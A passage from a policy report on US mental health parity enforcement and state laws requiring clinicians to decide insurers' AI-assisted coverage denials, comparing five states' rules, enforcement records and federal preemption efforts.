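| Notices that an analysis was insufficient | 14 | 62 |
| Initial findings of a violation | 25 | 9 |
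| Final findings of a violation | 5 | 10 |

All five of the Labor Department's final findings involved prior authorisation. CMS found that some plans reviewed psychiatric hospital stays more often than medical ones and approved them for shorter periods.

The Labor Department says its work led to corrections affecting more than 18 million people in over 39,000 plans. That figure counts everyone in the corrected plans, including people who had not lost care. The total can grow quickly because the department often deals with a company that runs many plans. One such company stopped excluding behaviour analysis for autism, notified 97 plans and reprocessed 1,407 denied claims worth about $1.05 million. The same approach could remove an unlawful referral rule from many employers' plans at once.

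EBSA now opens far fewer of these reviews. The Department of Labor told Congress in 2023 that it had sent 182 request letters between February 2021 and July 2022. That is more than four times as many as it sent in the two years to July 2025. Only 25 of the 182 letters date from the last nine months of the 2021–22 period, so most of the drop came early and the change of administration in 2025 can't explain it.

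The Labor Department inspector general's *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025) reports that EBSA could not fine plans for parity violations or bring cases against everyone responsible, and that it made little use of many of the tools it did have. The report also found that reviews took up to three years. A routing algorithm could change several times in that period.

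Extra funding for this work ended in December 2024. A former Labor Department official has warned that enforcement cuts give employers a false sense of security (Randall, 2026, *HR leaders warned not to ease up on benefits compliance*). In June 2026, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the department more money and explicit authority to hold insurers accountable.

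States can be tougher on the insurers they regulate, whereas the Labor Department has no power to fine an insurer for a parity violation. Georgia's insurance commissioner announced more than $20 million in fines against 22 insurers after audits found over 6,000 violations, according to a letter from the American Psychiatric Association (2025). The violations included improper prior authorisation and unclear reviews of medical necessity. The fines average about $900,000 per insurer, or roughly $3,300 per violation, which a large insurer could easily afford. Georgia's action does not help people in self-funded plans.

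### Wit v. United Behavioral Health

An insurer can satisfy parity law by being equally strict with mental health care and medical care. Patients in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* argued instead that an insurer's criteria must match generally accepted standards of treatment. They sued under ERISA after the company refused to cover outpatient, intensive outpatient or residential care.

In 2019, Joseph Spero, a federal magistrate judge in California, ruled for the patients after a trial. He found that the company's financial interests had influenced its guidelines, which focused on immediate crises and gave too little weight to patients' underlying conditions. In 2020, he ordered the company to reprocess about 67,000 claims.

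The Ninth Circuit overturned much of this. In its final opinion, in August 2023, the court held that the plans excluded treatment outside generally accepted standards but did not require coverage of all treatment within them. It also rejected class-wide reprocessing as a remedy for the denied-benefits claims, and sent part of the dispute over the company's duties to plan members back to Spero.

The appeal decision makes it harder to challenge a primary-care-first rule only on the ground that psychiatrists consider it bad practice. Patients would need a plan term that promises more, much as the patients suing Cigna rely on a promise that a medical director would decide. *Trump administration takes on mental health parity* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a 2023 *Health Affairs* analysis of the case, which found that some insurers had undercut parity by using internal guidelines contrary to professional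 standards.

### What employers, insurers and advocates want

Employers say they support parity but can't tell what counts as compliance. The Business Group on Health, which represents large employers, sees "significant gaps in the guidance". Employers also complain that regulators can hold them liable for clinician shortages they do not control, and that investigations can last a year or more. The complaint about shortages is fair when a region has few psychiatrists, but an employer controls whether its plan has a referral rule.

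Insurers object mainly to rules that go beyond the statute. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association warned that the 2024 rule could increase care that was not clinically recommended. In *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System*, published by an association of behavioural health insurers, Kathryn Cohen (2026) asks for clearer definitions, a right to appeal findings, and "safe harbors" that would protect plans that meet set standards. A plan might qualify, for example, by showing that its prior authorisation is no stricter for mental health care. An insurer could then qualify even if its software sent psychiatric patients to primary care without any formal request for approval, unless the standard also counted those rerouted patients.

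The American Psychiatric Association objects to the plan to replace the 2024 rule and wants regulators to impose real consequences for violations. Advocates also point to low pay. A Kennedy Forum analysis cited by Bettelheim found that four large insurance networks paid 16% to 59% less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical health care. Differences in training and services may explain some of that gap. But low pay discourages psychiatrists from joining a network, and an insurer could then cite the resulting waits as its reason for requiring a referral.

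Insurers should have to measure unequal results, as advocates argue, because patients can't see them. Insurers are also right that a difference in results needs an explanation before anyone calls it discrimination. A regulator could address both points by requiring the blind check from the worked example for every specialty and comparing how many patients the software wrongly sent to primary care in each.

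### Plans the law does not reach

Parity law applies to most employer plans, Medicaid managed care and policies sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, according to Oliver Wyman's *Why insurers must stay vigilant on mental health parity*. The regulation exempts some small employers and plans whose costs rise enough because of parity. It does not require an employer plan to cover mental health care at all, although other laws require many plans to do so.

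The parity law does not cover Medicare, including Medicare Advantage, or the combined Medicare and Medicaid plans in which Optum reviews routine therapy. The parity test also generally does not apply where a state's Medicaid programme pays clinicians directly. UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage referral rule exempts mental health providers. If the company ended that exemption, or even required referrals only for psychiatrists, members could not use the parity law to stop it.

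## State laws that require a clinician to decide denials

At least 12 states now limit how insurers may use AI to review care, mostly by requiring a clinician to make or approve each denial. Unlike parity law, these laws regulate who decides. They clearly apply to formal denials, but it is less clear whether they protect a patient whom software sends to a family doctor first.

KFF counted nine states with such laws in April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. California and Illinois passed theirs in 2024. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas for 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) adds Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes a narrower Indiana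 law on downcoding, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the clinician billed. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) counts 33 laws in 22 states by the end of July, but that total includes every use of AI in health care.

*Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) found 143 state bills introduced between January 2022 and May 2025 that could affect AI in mental health care. Only 10 dealt with payment or insurance, and 49 required a human to take part in some essential step.

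### Five laws compared

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, Illinois's *Utilization review program registration* and Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025.

| | Software covered | What it may not do | Who must decide | What insurers disclose | State oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
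| California | AI, algorithms and other software tools | Deny, delay or modify care | A clinician competent in the clinical issue | Use of the tool, in policies available on request | State may inspect the tool |
| Washington | AI; other algorithms for denials only | Deny, delay or modify care as the sole means | A licensed clinician | Share of denials aided by AI, to the state | State may audit policies for using AI |
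| Colorado | AI systems | Serve as the only basis for a denial | A clinician competent in the clinical issue | How and where they use AI, to the state | Insurers must keep audit logs |
| Illinois | "Algorithmic automated process" | Make a denial | A "clinical peer" | Policies on the algorithm, to the state | Registration every two years |
| Texas | Algorithms that use "data-based analytics" | Make a denial "wholly or partly" | A clinician, under existing law | Reasons and criteria, in the denial letter | State may inspect at any time |

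A diagnosis-code flag can be a simple list, so whether a state's law covers it depends on how the law defines the software. California's wording covers such a list, and Illinois's probably does too. Washington defines AI as software trained on data. A separate sentence in its law bars other algorithms from denying care without human review, but it does not mention delaying or changing a request, so a fixed rule could apparently still do either. Texas does not define "data-based analytics", and an insurer could argue that comparing two codes isn't analytics. Colorado uses the definition in the state's general AI law.

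California, Washington and Colorado also forbid software to base a decision solely on data about groups of patients. The same laws require insurers to make sure the software uses the patient's clinical history and circumstances where they apply. A flag based only on the diagnosis code F32.A (unspecified depression) would not meet that requirement, even if an insurer could argue that the code is data about an individual.

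In California and Washington, the insurer's reviewing clinician must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances before refusing care. The Washington bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that "only physicians should have the power" to deny care, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). But the law also lets other licensed professionals deny care within their scope of practice, so a psychologist could presumably refuse a request for therapy.

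Texas has the strictest wording, but its meaning is uncertain. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have stopped insurers from using automated systems even to suggest a denial or help make one. Legislators dropped those words but kept the ban on automated systems making a denial "wholly or partly". A physician can therefore probably still look at a model's recommendation, although a patient could argue that the model then partly made the decision. The National Health Law Program reads the law more narrowly, as a ban on automated denials without human oversight.

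The laws also cover different stages of care. California's and Illinois's apply before, during and after treatment, and Texas's covers both proposed care and care already provided. Washington's AI rules concern prior authorisation, so they would probably not have applied to ALERT, which was used to question therapy that needed no approval. California also bars insurers from stopping ongoing treatment until the treating clinician has been told and has agreed to a care plan.

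None of the five laws appears to require the denial letter to state whether the insurer used AI. California's letters to clinicians must name the professional responsible for the decision and give a direct phone number, and Washington's must list that person's credentials and specialties. Starting in January 2027, insurers in Utah will have to tell patients if they use AI to review requests.

### When sending a patient to primary care counts as a denial

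Suppose a therapist asks a plan to cover a psychiatrist's assessment, and software approves a visit to a family doctor instead. If the insurer bases that decision on medical necessity, the five laws probably apply as follows, though a regulator or court could read them differently.

| | Can software make this change alone? | Can the patient challenge it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | Yes, through a grievance |
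| Washington | No, if the software is AI | Yes, through an appeal |
| Colorado | Possibly, if the change is not a denial | The act does not say |
| Illinois | No | Yes, through an appeal |
| Texas | Only if the change is not an adverse determination | Only if it is an adverse determination |

Washington treats approval of a "service less intensive" than the one requested as an adverse determination. This probably covers approving a family doctor's appointment when a psychiatrist's assessment was requested, because the assessment is more specialised, though an insurer could argue that the appointment is a different service rather than a less intensive one.

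Illinois's *Public Act 103-0656* has the most detailed definition of a denial. It includes decisions that replace the requested service with an alternative without the patient's or clinician's agreement, or that require the patient to try an alternative first. Unless the request came through a medical exceptions procedure, these decisions count as denials only if the plan does not exclude the requested service and the alternative is no riskier and at least as likely to help.

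Oddly, a patient who argues that a family doctor would be less likely to help seems not to meet the last condition. That patient could still rely on the general definition, which covers a benefit the insurer denies or reduces because the request doesn't meet its requirements for setting or level of care. The act also lists "denial of referral to specialist physicians" among the disputes that can go to external review.

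In Texas, a decision is adverse only if the insurer finds the care experimental, or not medically necessary or appropriate. An insurer could therefore argue that asking a patient to see someone else before a psychiatrist is not an adverse decision. Colorado's clinician rule covers a "denial of coverage", so an insurer could make much the same argument there. Iowa's law, by contrast, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis to deny, delay or "downgrade" a request, according to Becker's.

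A referral requirement written into the plan is harder to challenge, because the insurer can refuse to pay when there was no referral without considering what the patient needs. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that state AI laws do not necessarily cover such administrative decisions. But if software uses the diagnosis to decide which patients need a referral, the insurer is making a clinical judgement, and a regulator would have a good argument for applying the clinician rule.

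If nobody has made a request, there is probably no adverse determination in any of the five states. This could happen when a patient opens an app, answers some questions and follows its advice to see a family doctor. California's law covers requests "by providers", and prior authorisation in Washington also starts with a request from a clinician or facility. Insurers already give AI advice outside this process. PYMNTS reports that Aetna's Care Paths tool recommends health and wellness programmes to members based on their conditions. An insurer that put its routing software in such a tool could avoid most of these laws. To prevent this, a state could require written notice and a right to object whenever a plan tells someone who asked for a specialist to see a family doctor first.

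A law on changes to requested care can require much more clinician review than a law on denials. In the earlier worked example, the flag sent 6,250 of 10,000 people to primary care. If all 10,000 requests came from clinicians and the insurer called none of its decisions denials, a law limited to denials might not require a clinician to review any of the 6,250, but under California's wording a clinician would have to decide all of them. California's rule also gives the insurer a reason to approve a specialist in doubtful cases, because software can approve requests without a clinician.

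Illinois also regulates how insurers use diagnosis codes. Reviewers may not routinely require clinicians to supply a numerical code before approving care, although they may ask for one if it is available. When they review care afterwards, they may use only the information the treating clinician had at the time. This would prevent an insurer from judging an emergency visit by a diagnosis made at the end of it. From 2028, another Illinois law will bar insurers from downcoding a claim solely because of its diagnosis codes. None of these rules stops an insurer from sorting new requests by codes it already has.

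### Whether a human reviewer changes the decision

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), so a clinician who reviews an AI recommendation may add little. The insurer cases also show that a reviewer may have too little time to disagree, or a target to meet. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim with PxDx. At that rate, one doctor could sign 6,250 decisions in about two hours, compared with more than 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

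California and Washington require a clinician to consider the patient's history, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a case could hardly have done so. But none of the five laws sets a minimum review time. A minimum would be easy to evade by leaving a file open, and it would waste time on obvious cases.

Insurers argue for letting AI approve requests quickly while clinicians remain responsible for denials. This division of work is sensible because a mistaken denial can harm the patient, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, and quick approvals leave clinicians more time for difficult cases. Washington, Colorado and Illinois expressly allow this arrangement.

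When software can approve requests but only a clinician can deny them, the denial rate still depends on how clinicians treat the cases they receive. Suppose software approves 850 of 1,000 requests and passes 150 to a clinician, and 100 of those 150 meet the criteria. A careful reviewer refuses the 50 that don't and mistakenly refuses five that do. Another reviewer, who takes the software's failure to approve as evidence against a request, refuses the same 50 and mistakenly refuses 50 that meet the criteria. The denial rate is 5.5% with the first reviewer and 10% with the second, although a clinician made every denial in both cases.

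Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that it is unclear how much effect the state laws will have (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*). The American Medical Association supports state rules that make insurers more accountable for their AI tools. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said doctors still face opaque decisions and delays.

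Insurers could test the effect of the software's suggestions by giving reviewers the same sample of files with and without them. Colorado's audit logs might also help regulators, if they record what the reviewer saw and for how long. Washington's new figure, the percentage of denials "aided by artificial intelligence", will be less useful because it could include denials where AI only summarised the notes, and it doesn't show whether a denial was right.

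Washington State collects some of the mental health data missing from the federal figures. Each large insurer must list the ten inpatient and ten outpatient mental health and substance use codes with the most approval requests, the highest approval rates and the most reversals on appeal. The state publishes these lists without naming the insurers. The lists omit ordinary therapy that needs no approval and patients whom an app sends elsewhere.

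### The insurers' pledge

Dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge in June 2025 to make prior authorisation easier. KFF reports that many insurers promised that year to have medical professionals review denials involving clinical issues. A voluntary promise can cover plans that state law does not, but an insurer can withdraw it.

*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some insurers had chosen not to sign an updated version of the pledge, and some said they would not carry out every part of it. AHIP, the industry's trade group, said that insurers had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorisations, a reduction of 11%, which implies that about 53 million remained. The total doesn't show how many of those eliminated were for mental health care, or whether insurers mainly dropped requirements for services they nearly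 always approved.

Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican physician who had helped announce the pledge, said it had "no teeth". Sabrina Corlette, who studies health insurance at Georgetown University, said insurers will do what makes financial sense for them without clear rules. The 11% reduction is still useful if it removed unnecessary paperwork, but it doesn't give patients a right to a clinician's decision.

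### Enforcement so far

Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The Texas law applies to plans issued or renewed since January 2026, Washington's took effect in June, and Colorado's has not yet taken effect. California's regulator must check compliance in its regular surveys of each health plan and can fine a plan for each failure. A health plan that wilfully violates the California law commits a crime.

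California's investigation of Kaiser's e-visit may become an early test of how state law applies to intake software. Patients fill out the e-visit questionnaire themselves, and the software recommends care before any clinician asks for it. The regulator may therefore have to decide whether this counts as reviewing a request.

Regulators also need staff who can examine the software. The fiscal note on the Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1139* (2026) projected no extra state spending or employees. Existing staff could probably read insurers' written disclosures, but testing a model would take much more work. Fines may not deter large insurers, which can easily absorb them, as Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* points out.

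### Self-funded plans and Medicaid

ERISA would probably override state AI laws for self-funded plans, according to KFF. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* estimates that states regulate coverage for about 90 million people and can't regulate it for 156 million people with employer coverage. The second number is too high, because states regulate the insurance policies that some employers buy.

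Illinois exempts self-funded plans from its law but covers the companies that review care for them, which could protect many of the patients in those plans. A company might challenge that provision under ERISA. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI.

States have more freedom with the plans they provide for their own employees. Washington's law covers its public employee programmes. Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee plans in September 2026, and its comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to adopt similar rules for all state-regulated plans (Golvala 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

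The laws differ in whether they cover Medicaid plans. California's AI provisions apply to Medi-Cal managed care plans only if the state obtains any necessary federal approval and does not put federal funding at risk. Washington's original bill, *SB 5395* (Washington State Legislature, 2025), included Medicaid. The final law excludes Medicaid managed care plans, although legislators wrote that they intend to add them "as soon as feasible".

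Colorado's law names the organisations that manage publicly funded behavioural care, so it covers some carve-outs directly. These organisations must keep audit logs and tell the state how they use AI. But the requirement that a clinician approve denials refers only to a "carrier's denial", so it is unclear whether it applies to them.

In June 2026, MACPAC recommended that CMS address automation and require qualified reviewers where states pay for care directly. This would set a more consistent national rule, but CMS does not have to adopt the recommendations. KFF notes that states can meanwhile use their contracts to make Medicaid plans disclose their use of AI.

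### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, and the Justice Department now has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order cannot itself override these laws. Congress could override them, but in 2025 Republicans failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget law.

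The administration tried again in 2026 with its AI Framework, which recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF says it is unclear whether Congress can set aside state consumer protections on coverage decisions.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, a clinician requirement might survive if it counted as ordinary insurance regulation. California required a clinician to make medical necessity denials before it added its AI provisions, so the older requirement could remain if Congress overrode only the newer provisions. Other states could protect their clinician requirements in the same way, by not mentioning AI in them.

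Six of the 12 states passed their laws after the order, despite the threat. The bills have also had bipartisan support. The Texas Senate passed its bill 30–0, and nobody in either house of Washington State's legislature voted against the final version of its bill. In a Fox News poll that KFF Health News cites, 63% of voters, including majorities in both parties, said they were very or extremely concerned about AI.

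The United States still had no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI in November 2026, according to Tanner. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, expects rules to keep differing between states for the next one to two years. If Congress overrode the state laws, patients would still have the federal protections in parity law, ERISA and Medicare's rules, but none of these gives everyone with private insurance the right to have a clinician decide denials.
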